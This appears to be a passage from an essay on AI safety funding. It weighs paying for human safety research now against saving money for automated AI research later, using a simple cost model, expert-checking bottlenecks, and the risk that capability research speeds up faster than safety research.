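Checking also takes people. Suppose AI systems do a thousand years' worth of safety research in one year and produce 4,000 results, each of which takes an expert a week to check. An expert can check about 50 a year, so the field needs 80 experts to check them all within the year. If it has 20, three quarters of the results go unchecked, and more money for AI won't help. Training a supervisor takes about three years, so a funder who starts training people when the results arrive will be too late. AI systems could do some of the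 checking, but the models in TASTE judged research badly.

Automated research needs a clear statement of the problem, a test of success and people who can judge the results. Early human work can supply all three. MIRI's early work, for example, helped define the problem of corrigibility, and an automated researcher can start from that definition today.

### One early year against a later budget

A simple model shows when early work is worth more than saved money. Suppose that:

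useful research = H + u × A

H is the number of years of human research done early, A is the number of years of automated research done later, and u is the share of the automated research that turns out to be useful. One human year costs as much as 30 automated years, roughly the cost ratio in TasteVal. For simplicity, saved money earns no interest and the price of automated research stays the same.

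If early and later work are substitutes, early work has no effect on u, the share of automated work that is useful. Suppose u is 20%, because much of the automated work addresses the wrong problem or nobody can tell whether it is right. The early human year adds 1 year of useful research. Saving the money buys 30 automated years, of which 6 are useful. Waiting therefore produces six times as much useful research, and it remains the better choice as long as more than one thirtieth of the automated work is useful.

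Now suppose the human researcher spends the year building a better test of success, which raises u from 20% to 21%. The test improves all the automated research, including work that other people pay for, so its value depends on how much of that research there will be:

| Automated research others will pay for | Useful years gained by saving the money | Useful years gained by building the test early |
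|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 6 | 1 |
| 600 years | 6 | 6 |
| 10,000 years | 6 | 100 |

When early work makes later work more productive, it is more valuable if there will be more later work. This counts against the third premise of the argument for waiting, that automated research will be so plentiful that early work hardly counts. Someone who expects 10,000 years of automated research should be glad to fund a test that makes even 0.1% more of it useful, since that adds 10 useful years, compared with 6 from saving.

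The one-point improvement is only an assumption, and nobody has measured how much a year of such work achieves. Many tests will be useless.

The result also depends on who can build the test. If AI systems can build it as well as a person, a funder can save the money, spend a thirtieth of it on the test and use the rest for research, so waiting is again the better choice. Early human work is better only if AI can't yet do that work when automated research begins, or if the work has to be finished by then. The weak results on judging proposals therefore matter more to the argument than the strong results on running experiments.

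### When capability research speeds up too

Capability researchers get the same automated help, and they have better metrics to optimise. A company can see within days whether a new training method makes its model better at programming. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says automation is increasingly important for safety research to keep pace, but calls measuring its success "enormously challenging". OpenAI's September report also warns that the company cannot assume safety will keep up.

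A small difference in how much AI speeds up capability and safety research compounds over time. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, capability research doubles the danger every eight months and safety research exactly offsets this. If AI then doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the danger rises by about 41% in eight months and doubles in sixteen, even though safety research is faster than before.

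A company could prevent this by giving safety a larger share of its automated researchers. But safety research has to compete for computing power with everything else a company wants to do. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, chip use for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A safety funder who saves money to spend later will be bidding for chips against companies that always have another use for them.

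A funder who waits for AI systems that can do most safety research may also have little time to spend the money. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration METR found is naively extrapolated and keeps compounding. The funder might then have only months to commission the work, check it and persuade companies to use it. If rushed spending in the last months before AGI is as inefficient as Cook and Corlouer guessed, most of the savings would be wasted.

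Short forecasts also weaken the case for some early projects. A three-year training programme that starts now would produce its first supervisors after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outdo human researchers. A two-year human project of mainly routine experiments is hard to justify too, because AI may finish the same experiments sooner. The case for stating problems clearly and building tests is stronger, since people can do useful work on them within months.

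The slower projects are still useful as insurance, because good automated researchers might be ten years away, and a field that stopped to wait would lose ten years of research and training.

Lifland and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their forecast: companies should pause or slow development, because they do not seem on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. A slowdown at the right moment would make saving money more attractive. If AI systems were good enough to do most safety research and companies held them at that level for several years, funders would have time to buy the cheap research, and people would have time to check it.
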